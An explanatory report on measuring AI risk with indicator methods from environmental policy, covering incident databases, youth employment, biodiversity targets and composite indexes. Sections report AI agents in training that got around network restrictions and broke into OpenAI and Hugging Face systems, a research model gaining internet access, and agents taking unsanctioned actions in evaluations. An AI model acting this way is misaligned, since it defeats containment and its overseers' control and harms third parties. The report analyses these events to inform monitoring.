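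The monitor has so many entries partly because it defines hazards and incidents broadly. Its hazards include a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. In one of its incidents, Claude accidentally deleted a professor's lecture notes, but the professor got the files back. The total is a poor measure of harm because it counts forecasts and political disputes alongside thefts.

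MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models sort the cases in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the cases easier to compare, but the tracker collects no cases of its own, so its figures have the same gaps as the database and cannot independently confirm the database's trends. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* notes that automation also lets analysts reclassify old cases whenever they change the categories, which keeps a series consistent.

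### Why more reports need not mean more harm

The number of reported cases depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm becomes public:

reported cases = users × cases of harm per user × share of cases reported

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration, except the number of users in the second year, which is close to the figure UN News (2026) gave for conversational AI.

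| | First year | Second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1 billion | 2.0 |
| Cases of harm per million users | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Cases of harm | 10,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 |
| Share of cases reported | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Reported cases | 200 | 600 | 3.0 |

Reports triple, although the harm per user falls by 40% and total harm rises by only a fifth. Conversely, if journalists lost interest and the share of cases reported fell to 1%, there would be 120 reports in the second year, and AI would seem to be getting safer while total harm grew. Catch rates have similarly misled fisheries managers by staying high while fish stocks fell.

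A health ministry that must treat the victims needs to know the total harm, while a regulator that wants to know whether products have become safer needs the harm per user. For some harms, the number of users is the wrong denominator. Someone who loses money to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice may never have used AI, so an agency would do better to report such losses per capita.

The OECD monitor partly corrects for press attention by showing incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news. The OECD points out that this share has fallen, but it can fall while incidents rise if coverage of other AI news, such as products and share prices, grows faster. For example, if 500 of 10,000 AI events are incidents in one year and 800 of 20,000 in the next, the share falls from 5% to 4% although there are 300 more incidents. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*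 sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have gained share, some have lost it, and the rest fluctuate. These are trends in media coverage, which may differ from trends in harm.

The least known number in the formula is the share of cases reported. An agency could estimate it with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The agency would compare two databases instead. If one contains 300 cases of voice-cloning fraud, the other contains 200, and 100 appear in both, the first contains half of the second's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, there are about 600. The method assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. When both databases rely on the news, well-publicised cases tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither, so the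 true number is probably higher.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. An agency could ask the same questions of a random sample of people or businesses each year, including those whose losses no newspaper reported. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so a survey that measures fraud well may still measure AI's part in it badly. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would help with cases only the companies can see.

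### Whether AI is costing young people jobs

Some harm never appears as an event. The OECD monitor lists 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident because press reports linked them to AI, but it cannot list a graduate whom nobody hired. To find out whether AI has reduced employment, researchers compare groups of workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several studies that combine a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records to see how the two are related.

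The best-known of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll data on millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since August 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

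The 19% is a gap between two groups and does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in less-exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put employment in exposed occupations at 89, a fall of 11%. Movement between the groups can also widen the gap. Suppose each group would have had 100 workers, but five would-be programmers become nurses instead. The groups then have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10%. Total employment is unchanged, though those five people may have lost a career they wanted.

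Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to a November 2026 Head Topics report on the Canadian study, youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the decline had another cause, at least in Canada.

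Some of these results are compatible because they measure different things. A company with 100 employees might normally lose ten a year and hire ten. If only eight leave and it hires eight, hiring has fallen by a fifth while headcount is still 100. Young people would notice this first, since they are trying to get hired.

The timing is also ambiguous. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, mentions other research that found reduced hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only that November, after interest rates had risen sharply. Higher rates may have hurt software companies, whose workers are highly exposed to AI, more than most employers. But higher rates don't easily explain why the American gap kept widening years later, or why it is confined to the young.

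The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted it. AI can replace some workers, but it can also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labour. An agency could report the American gap under impacts as a loss that AI may have contributed to, alongside the French and Canadian findings. It should not convert the 19% into a number of jobs destroyed by AI.

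### An event with limited harm and large implications

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps.

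The known damage was small. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials, and no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. Yet Saxe, a specialist interviewed by Scientific American, expects people to look back on the event as an inflection point in AI safety.

The OECD monitor has at least two entries for the event, one from July and one from August, so anyone who adds up entries counts it more than once. Both classify it as an incident because harm occurred, and the August entry lists the harm as economic and reputational. On the OECD's scale, the event could have counted as a serious hazard if the agents had been stopped just before they did any damage. Because they did a little, it is classified as an incident, like the deleted lecture notes, and the label doesn't show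 its potential for much worse harm.

An agency could avoid this by grading every event separately for actual and potential harm. Here, the grade for actual harm would be low. The grade for potential harm would need an explanation of what would have to change for the harm to become severe, such as more capable agents or a hospital as the target. The agency should not turn that explanation into an expected number of victims. The UN panel itself gives no probability for a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), distinguishes what the event showed from what might happen in future and warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones.

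In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They consider the event a familiar failure of secure design and corporate oversight. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving them a fixed goal and few legitimate ways to reach it. They also object to treating the agents' written messages as evidence of humanlike intentions, and argue that existing corporate liability is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes.

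The two sides agree on more than the headline suggests. In its press release, the panel calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", and Tucker and colleagues quote its statement that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". They disagree mainly about what deserves most attention. Liability has a weakness in a case like this one, because limited damage would lead to only limited compensation, however serious the warning. But the warning does not excuse OpenAI's poor containment, which would have been a fault even if the agents had done nothing unexpected.

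DPSIR lets an agency record both findings without choosing between them. The agents' tendency to break restrictions is evidence about a pressure. OpenAI is part of society too, so the weak barriers around the agents belong under state, as does the delay before OpenAI noticed the breach, which lasted days according to the OECD's July entry. The exposed data and credentials are the impact, and any changes the companies made afterwards are a response. All these records should carry one event number so that nobody counts them as separate incidents, and a cross-reference to the agency's list of near misses would keep the warning visible.

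The classification may also change as investigators learn more. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An agency should date each classification and keep the earlier ones on record. Otherwise a later edition could show misalignment rising and security failures falling when only the labels had changed.

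## Measuring responses by their effects

Good news is easier to report about responses than about the other four categories. Governments and companies announce their laws, funds and safety policies, so an agency can count them without measuring anything else. That count can rise every year while the problem gets worse, as has happened in nature conservation.

A response indicator can measure adoption, implementation or effect. Adoption means that a law, policy or commitment exists, and implementation means that people carry it out. A response has an effect if a pressure, state or impact differs from what it would have been without the response. The table applies these definitions to a nature reserve and to a hypothetical programme against cyberattacks.

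| | Nature reserve | Programme to update hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The government declares the area protected | Parliament votes the money |
| Implementation | Rangers patrol the area and stop illegal logging | Hospitals install the updates |
| Effect | More forest survives than would have without the reserve | Fewer break-ins succeed than would have without the programme |

Effect is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A comparison group can help. Suppose an agency hires testers to attack two groups of similar hospitals, before and after one group gets the money. The testers' success rate falls from 20% to 8% in the funded hospitals. In the others it falls from 20% to 16%, perhaps because suppliers have improved their software. The programme then accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points, and looking only at the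 funded hospitals would overstate its effect by half.

### The biodiversity target for 2010

In 2002 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a global conservation treaty, promised to reduce the rate of biodiversity loss significantly by 2010. Butchart, Walpole and colleagues (2010), in *Global Biodiversity*, gathered 31 indicators to find out whether the parties had succeeded. They grouped the indicators under headings close to those of DPSIR, and 24 of the indicators had enough data to show a trend.

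| Group | Trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State of biodiversity | 8 of 10 declining | Live coral cover down 38% and mangrove area down 19% since 1980 |
| Pressures | 5 of 5 rising | Humanity's consumption of natural resources up 78% since 1970 |
| Responses | 6 of 6 rising | Extent of protected areas up 400% since 1970 |
| Benefits to people | 3 of 3 declining | Populations of the vertebrates people use down 15% since 1970 |

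The promise was to slow the rate of loss, so a continuing decline did not by itself mean failure. Butchart and colleagues set each indicator to 1 in its first year, combined the indicators in each group, and looked for statistically significant bends in the curves. If the loss had slowed, the state curve would have bent upwards. Its most recent bend, in 1972, was downwards. Few indicators had data for the 1970s, so they also tried starting the curve in 1980, and found a downward bend in 2004. They concluded that the world had very probably missed the target. The responses were still growing, but more slowly than before.

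Several of the response indicators measured how widely responses had been adopted. By 2009, for example, 55% of countries had laws against invasive species. Large growth rates could also mislead. The area of certified sustainable forest grew by about 12,000% between 1995 and 2008, but it started from almost nothing.

The best evidence on implementation was a single estimate with no trend. Management was sound in 22% of protected areas, basic in 65% and clearly inadequate in 13%. Protected areas covered 12% of the world's land at the time, so if the soundly managed ones were of average size, they covered less than 3% of that land.

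### From the Aichi targets to Yerevan

In 2010 governments met in the Japanese prefecture of Aichi and agreed on 20 new targets for 2020, known as the Aichi targets. The Convention's final review, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), found that the world had fully achieved none of them and partially achieved six. One of the six called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea. Governments had roughly reached those areas but had not met the target's management standards. The reviewers also split the targets into 60 elements. They judged that seven had been achieved, 38 showed progress, and 13 showed no progress or were moving in the wrong direction. They could not assess the other two.

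The next agreement, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of December 2022, has 23 targets for 2030, and its indicators are better in some ways. Butchart and colleagues had used the total number of alien species in Europe, which can keep rising even when few new ones arrive. The new indicator is the rate at which alien species establish themselves, which would fall if border controls worked.

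Other indicators still count adoption. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring framework for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2025) lists the indicators that every country should report. For six of the 23 targets, including those on climate change and sustainable consumption, the only listed indicator is the number of countries that have adopted policies or taken certain measures. IUCN NL's *The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* explains that these yes/no indicators fill gaps where data are hard to collect. For protected areas, the main indicator is the area covered, and countries may choose whether to break it down by how effectively they manage it.

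In July 2026 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity published a scorecard in its *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026). The table gives the scorecard's figures for three targets.

| | Species extinction | Effects of climate change on biodiversity | Sustainable consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries whose national targets cover at least half of the global target's elements | 70% | 62% | 37% |
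| National targets on track or achieved, according to the countries | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| Progress according to indicators | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Countries that reported some quantitative data | 68% | 18% | 19% |
| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The indicator scores measure different things. The main indicators for extinction are extinction risk and the share of populations large enough to keep their genetic diversity, which both describe the state of nature. The 75% for consumption is probably due largely to the existence of policies, since the same scorecard mentions persistently high material footprints in some countries. However, counting policies does not always produce a high score. The six targets with only a policy count average 50% on the indicators, compared with 45% for the other 17.

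The climate target has the highest overall score of the 23 targets, although fewer than a fifth of countries supplied quantitative data for it. Half of the indicators that countries submitted for this target were improving, which the secretariat took as a sign "that actions implemented are generally effective". That conclusion goes too far, because indicators can improve for reasons unrelated to those actions, and half of them did not improve. Elsewhere in the summary, the secretariat says more cautiously that it cannot attribute all the observed changes to actions taken since 2022, and that it is too early to detect any effect of the agreement on biodiversity.

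The final version of the review came out in October 2026. By then nearly 90% of the parties had set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets they had assessed were on track, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Later that month the parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, and noted "with deep concern" that the world would miss the 2030 targets unless action accelerated rapidly, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Developed countries had also failed to provide the $20 billion a year they had promised developing countries by 2025.

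The conference's main answer was the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities such as reforming harmful subsidies and improving monitoring. It contains no new targets, according to Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) says progress will be judged by changes in policies, delivery of resources, and measurable improvements for nature and people. These three measures correspond closely to adoption, implementation and effect, though an improvement counts as an effect only if the response caused it.

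### Why nature kept declining

Delay is one possible explanation. A new law takes years to change how people farm or fish, and a forest takes decades to grow back. The 2026 review covers only the first few years of an agreement, which is a good reason not to call that agreement a failure yet.

Delay is a less convincing explanation for 2010. In DPSIR terms, when a response works by reducing a pressure, the pressure should fall before the state recovers. Sulphur emissions in Europe fell before the fish returned to Norway's lakes. In the study by Butchart and colleagues, all five pressures were still rising and none had significantly slowed, so the responses had not reduced them. This test does not work for every response, because a reserve can protect a forest by keeping loggers out without reducing the demand for timber.

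The responses may also have been too weak, or aimed at the wrong causes. A reserve does little about nitrogen that falls from the air or a warming climate. The Convention's 2026 review found that harmful subsidies, consumption, business and finance were still among the areas furthest behind. Environment ministries can usually create a reserve themselves, but they have little power over these areas. The sea also has much less protection than the land. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) estimates that existing commitments would protect only around 12% of the ocean by 2030, against a target of 30%.

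Some responses clearly worked. Butchart and colleagues report that conservation prevented the extinction of at least 16 bird species between 1994 and 2004. *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* estimates that without conservation, two to four times as many bird and mammal species would have died out in the decade before 2020. Responses may therefore have helped even when the state worsened, since it might have worsened faster without them.

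An improvement does not prove that a response worked. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from 2.8 million hectares in 2003–2004 to 1.3 million in 2007–2008, but Butchart and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better law enforcement and how much from an economic slowdown that reduced demand. The problem can also drive the response, because governments may adopt more policies when a problem gets worse.

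Counting the wrong things can explain why rising response figures were of so little use as a warning of the decline, but it cannot explain the decline itself. Butchart and colleagues had little direct information on whether the responses worked. The evidence best fits the explanation that responses helped particular species and places but were too small, and often aimed too far from the main causes, to offset the growing pressures.

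### Whether indicators influence policy

Better indicators help only if somebody acts on them. POINT, a research project funded by the European Union from 2008 to 2011, studied how policymakers use indicators. Its researchers found that officials rarely based decisions directly on indicators. More often, indicators gradually changed how people thought about a problem, or gave them arguments for positions they already held.

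*Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed over 3,000 studies of a much larger exercise, the 17 goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015 and tracks with more than 200 indicators. It found that the goals had mostly changed how governments and others talk about sustainable development, and that changes to laws or budgets were rare. The review covers the goals as a whole, so it cannot isolate the influence of the indicators. It also includes studies from only about the first five years.

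A regular report on AI risk would itself be a response, and its publisher could judge it in the same way. Publishing the report counts as adoption, officials consulting it before they make decisions counts as implementation, and officials deciding differently as a result counts as an effect. Counting how often officials cite the report would not be enough to show an effect, because they may cite it to support a decision they have already made.

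Critical loads for acid rain had more influence than most indicators because negotiators used them to calculate national emission cuts. An AI indicator could play a similar role in decisions if it had a trigger, a value set in advance that requires a specific action when reached.

### What AI governance indexes count

AI policy already has many responses to count. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found more than 40 types of governance instrument, but little measurement of how well they work in the real world. The panel also warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

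Even adoption is harder to measure than it looks. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe that existing policy trackers often list a country's instruments without recording what duties these impose, on whom, or with what legal force. They studied jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, and broke the instruments down into individual provisions in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a provision was absent.

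Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. An agency that counted countries with "AI evaluation" would not distinguish between a laboratory that can only publish its results and a regulator that can stop a release.

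A binding law may also have less effect than a voluntary code, since a company may ignore a law that nobody enforces but follow a code because its customers insist on it. Schwab and colleagues' work gives a much better measure of adoption, but an agency would need inspections, court records or company data to find out how responses are implemented.

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares countries from a human rights perspective. Its second edition (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*) has 38 indicators in three groups. The first group scores policies and government initiatives on 17 subjects, such as children's rights, human oversight, and safety and security. The second covers the involvement of civil society organisations. The third covers "enabling conditions", such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of devices.

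The policy scores combine official frameworks, which are evidence of adoption, with initiatives, which can be evidence of implementation. A country's score for "AI-facilitated misinformation and violence", one of the policy subjects, depends on what the government has adopted and started, so misinformation could rise along with the score. Many of the enabling conditions belong under "state" in a DPSIR report. They may also have little to do with AI policy, since a country with strong courts would do well on the rule of law even if it had never regulated AI.

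The index measures conduct most directly when it deducts points from governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks. This matters because a government can publish excellent principles and still use such systems. But the penalty depends on evidence that researchers can find, so a secretive government might avoid it more easily than an open one. The index can help show whether countries are turning their commitments into practice, as Adeleke and colleagues intend, but it does not measure whether AI causes less harm as a result.

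The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave each of eight developers letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The highest overall grade was a C+. Much of the evidence concerned adoption and implementation, such as whether a company had published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and what tests it ran before releasing a model.

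The area of current harms also included the results of public safety tests. These results measure pressure, so they are closer to an effect than a published policy is, though they do not show which of the company's policies affected them. An agency could also ask each developer for cases in which its safety framework changed a decision, such as by delaying a release. If a company has had a framework for years and cannot name any such case, either its models never came near the framework's limits or the framework has not affected its decisions.

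### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the second pause and the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The most advanced models now train without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

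An agency that counted responses would enter two pauses in its table. It could check whether they were implemented by looking at records of how much computing the affected projects used on those dates. The 35-second figure also belongs under implementation, and inspectors could test it with unannounced drills.

The September pause probably had little direct effect on capabilities. If the time horizons of OpenAI's models were doubling every 3.6 months, in line with METR's trend, and progress stopped completely for 11 days, those horizons would afterwards be about 7% shorter than without the pause. The company could also make up some of the delay later, for example if its researchers had spent those days planning their next experiments. The pause may have mattered much more by giving staff time to repair the barriers.

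To measure that effect, the agency would need to know how often models got around the barriers before and after the changes. A few months without a case would be weak evidence. Suppose one training job in 1,000 had previously led to unauthorised access, and OpenAI then completed 1,000 jobs without a case. Even if the barriers were no better than before, there would be a 37% chance of this result. The company would need about 3,000 jobs without a case to bring that chance down to 5%. Companies also tend to pause just after something has gone wrong, so the following period would often look better even if they had changed nothing.

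Deliberate tests produce data faster. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. OpenAI could collect similar figures by using its own models to test the barriers, but a new model may find more gaps because it is more capable, even if the barriers have improved. The company could run the same older model against the old and the new barriers, with the same tools and number of attempts. The difference in the number of gaps found would measure the effect of the repairs. A separate test with the newest model would show whether the repairs were sufficient for the systems OpenAI was now training.

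The August pause is harder to assess because it covered only some reinforcement learning, and its purpose may have had nothing to do with internet access. The September incident happened within about five weeks of the announcement, but that does not necessarily show that the pause failed. A developer that wants others to be able to judge a pause should state, before work resumes, what the pause is meant to change and which measurement would show that change.

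## Choosing indicators and combining them

An agency that monitored AI under all five DPSIR headings could think of hundreds of indicators but would have the resources to collect only some of them. The OECD, which has prepared environmental indicators for more than 40 years, also warns that a large set tends to clutter the overview that users want. The agency would therefore have to decide which indicators to keep and whether to combine any of them into a single number.

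### Tests for an indicator

The OECD applies three criteria to indicators. An indicator should be relevant to policy, so that its users can act on it. It should be analytically sound, with a solid scientific basis. It should also be measurable, so good data must exist or be collectable at a reasonable cost. The OECD calls this an ideal and does not expect every indicator to meet all three criteria in practice.

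The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who prepare EU policies, uses the acronym RACER for five criteria. Indicators should be relevant to the policy's objectives, accepted by staff and stakeholders, credible to non-experts, easy to monitor and robust against manipulation. The manual's other criteria include that changes in the indicator should be attributable to the policy and show up within a reasonable time.

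*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) is about how institutions bring science to policymakers, so its criteria apply to a whole assessment as well as to a single indicator. It argues that these efforts are more likely to work when they make information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Salient information bears on a decision somebody has to make, credible information convinces experts, and legitimate information comes from a process that the people affected consider fair.

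"Credible" thus means something different here than in RACER, and an indicator can meet one definition more easily than the other. Anyone can understand that an AI model has a time horizon of 27 hours, but experts would insist on also stating which tasks the figure covers and how often the model fails at them.

Other criteria conflict too. If an agency lets AI developers help choose the tests for their models, the developers are more likely to accept the results, but campaigners may stop trusting the results. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, looks at these trade-offs in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, where the same information has to satisfy several audiences.

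The most common conflict is probably between ease of measurement and relevance. To find out how pesticides affect pollinators, officials would like to know how much farmers spray, but this is difficult to monitor. The Commission's manual suggests using pesticide sales instead, because they indicate the most that farmers could have used. But if farmers began spraying the same amount while their crops were in flower, more bees might die without any change in sales. Chip sales are a similarly convenient substitute for AI use.

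Ease strongly influences which indicators agencies choose. Niemeijer and de Groot collected 34 selection criteria from published lists, and the most common was that an indicator should not demand too many resources. They also observe that national and global studies tend to use indicators of drivers and pressures, for which statistics often already exist. An AI report compiled this way would have many figures on investment and chips but few on whether hospitals could cope with an attack.

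### Choosing indicators as a set

Only three of the 34 criteria concern how indicators relate to one another. Most lists would therefore let an agency choose ten excellent indicators that all measure nearly the same thing. Niemeijer and de Groot want agencies to draw a causal network before they choose anything. Their method has two parts, condensed here into six steps:

1. Define the subject and its limits, including what to treat as outside the system.
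2. List the factors that matter, without deciding yet how to measure them. Niemeijer and de Groot call these "abstract indicators". They suggest starting with pressures, which are usually more concrete than drivers, then working forward to responses and finally back to drivers.
3. Draw arrows from causes to effects.
4. Ask a specific question, and settle the scale of the study, the data available and the part of the DPSIR chain that matters most.
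5. Find the key nodes. Many arrows leave a root node, many arrive at an end-of-chain node, and a central node has many arrows arriving, leaving or both.
6. Choose a concrete measure for each node that the question requires. The usual tests, such as cost and data quality, come in only at this point.

A much simplified network for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, drawn here as an illustration, might look like this:

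- AI capability → more skilled attackers → more break-ins → more lost days of care
- AI capability → defenders find flaws faster → more fixes → fewer unpatched flaws
- hospital budgets → faster installation of fixes → fewer unpatched flaws
- fewer unpatched flaws → fewer break-ins
- staff shortages → more lost days of care

AI capability is a root node because it helps both attackers and defenders. Unpatched flaws are a central node, and lost days of care are at the end of the chain. If the agency wants to know whether hospitals are getting easier to break into, it should measure unpatched flaws. Their number is unknown, so it might instead use the median number of days hospitals take to install a fix.

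The choice of indicators depends on the question. To find out how much harm the attacks do, the agency would measure lost days of care. It would also need figures on staff shortages, so that it did not blame the attacks for operations that hospitals cancelled for lack of nurses. To explain a rise in break-ins, it would need to measure both AI capability and the speed of repairs. Niemeijer and de Groot would therefore sometimes choose an indicator with a slightly lower score, if the agency could not connect cause and effect without it.

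The method depends on the quality of the network. This one has no arrow for criminals who trick an employee into revealing a password, so an agency that relied on it might see repairs improve while break-ins increased. Specialists would also disagree about which arrows to include, but they could at least identify the ones they disputed. Nobody could do that with the OECD's and the EEA's ozone indicators, because the choices behind them were not documented.

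### Four AI indicators compared

The next table rates four possible indicators from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Time to patch is the number of days organisations take to install a fix for a software flaw. The ratings are rough judgements for illustration, and no agency has adopted them.

| Test | Training compute | Time horizon | Reported incidents | Time to patch |
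|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Analytical soundness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of measurement | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Acceptance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness against manipulation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Training compute has a clear unit, but it is only distantly connected to harm, because developers can learn to get more capability from the same number of calculations. The time horizon is closer to what a model can do, but it gets the lowest rating for ease because long tasks are expensive to prepare. Incident reports concern actual harm, and databases already collect them, but their number depends on journalists and editors, and companies can keep incidents quiet. Time to patch describes the state of society, though only for cyberattacks.

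Other people could reasonably give different ratings. A regulator deciding which models to examine might give training compute a 3 for relevance, since a developer can state the figure before anyone uses the model. A health ministry would have little use for it. The time horizon might deserve a 3 for soundness as a measure of growth but a 1 as a measure of level, since the trend is more reliable than the level. The rating for time to patch depends largely on when counting starts. Counting from the discovery of a flaw includes the supplier's delay in writing a fix, while counting from the fix's release measures only the hospital's delay.

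The totals also depend on the weights. Reported incidents tie for first place with 13 points if relevance counts double, but for last with 11 if soundness does. The agency could avoid totals and require at least a 2 on every test, but then only time to patch would pass, and the report would contain no information about AI. The agency would do better to keep the time horizon despite its low total, because the set needs a measure of capability, and to spend money improving it on the test where it scored badly.

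### How averaging changes the message

A total of ratings is a simple composite index, a single number made by weighting and combining several others. The method of combining them can matter as much as the data. Suppose ten animal populations have 1,000 members each, and one falls by 99%, to 10 animals, while the other nine stay the same.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of animals | Down 9.9% |
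| Geometric mean of the ten changes | Down 36.9% |
| Median change | None |
| Populations in decline | 10% |

To get the geometric mean of ten numbers, one multiplies them and takes the tenth root. Nine populations have a ratio of 1 and the other has a ratio of 0.01:

(0.01 × 1⁹)^(1/10) = 0.631

All four results are correct. The geometric mean is useful because a doubling and a halving cancel out (2 × 0.5 = 1) and a rare species counts as much as a common one. But it is very sensitive to values near zero. If the shrinking population had fallen to one animal instead of ten, the total would hardly change, while the geometric mean would be down 50%. If the last animal died, the geometric mean would be zero, as though all ten populations had disappeared.

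### The dispute over the Living Planet Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organisation WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish every two years. It tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The 2026 edition reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that this does not mean the world has lost 73% of its animals or that 73% of populations are shrinking. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable.

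To calculate the Living Planet Index, analysts work out each population's change in size from one year to the next. They take the geometric mean of these changes for each species, then for groups such as birds, then for regions, and finally for land, fresh water and sea. They multiply the previous year's index by the result. Groups and regions with more species get more weight, to correct for the shortage of tropical populations in the database. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) found that the same data gave a decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 with this weighting, and 20% without it.

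In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines, 2.4% of the 14,700 they studied. The global trend changed from a loss of more than 50% to slight growth. Removing the worst cases improves any average, and removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations instead increased the loss to 71%. The test shows that a few populations strongly influence the index, but it does not show that the decline is not real.

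Leung and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones. The typical populations, 98.6% of the total, had no overall trend, though three groups in the Indo-Pacific were clearly declining: land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals. The distinction matters to conservationists because a general decline and a few collapses need different remedies. But most of the extreme trends came from populations with few counts. Excluding populations with fewer than ten counts removed nearly all the extreme clusters, along with 52% of the data.

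*Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) argues that the index's method exaggerates declines, partly because the data are sparse. For example, one pair of surveys of a stable population of three animals might count three and then five, and another pair might count three and then one. Both errors are two animals, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.75. The index therefore falls by about a quarter even though the population hasn't changed.

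Zeros cause another problem because the calculation uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. The index team therefore adds 1% of a population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero. The choice of 1% is arbitrary. More series end with a zero than begin with one, because ecologists seldom start counting where there are no animals. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the decline since 1970 shrank from 67% to 48%.

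The critics also found that four records of a single viper population from the 1970s had changed the index for land animals in Europe, northern Asia and North Africa from a rise of 72% to a fall of 17%. The index team has since dropped that population. The team says it did so in 2020, but the critics say it did so only after they had posted their findings.

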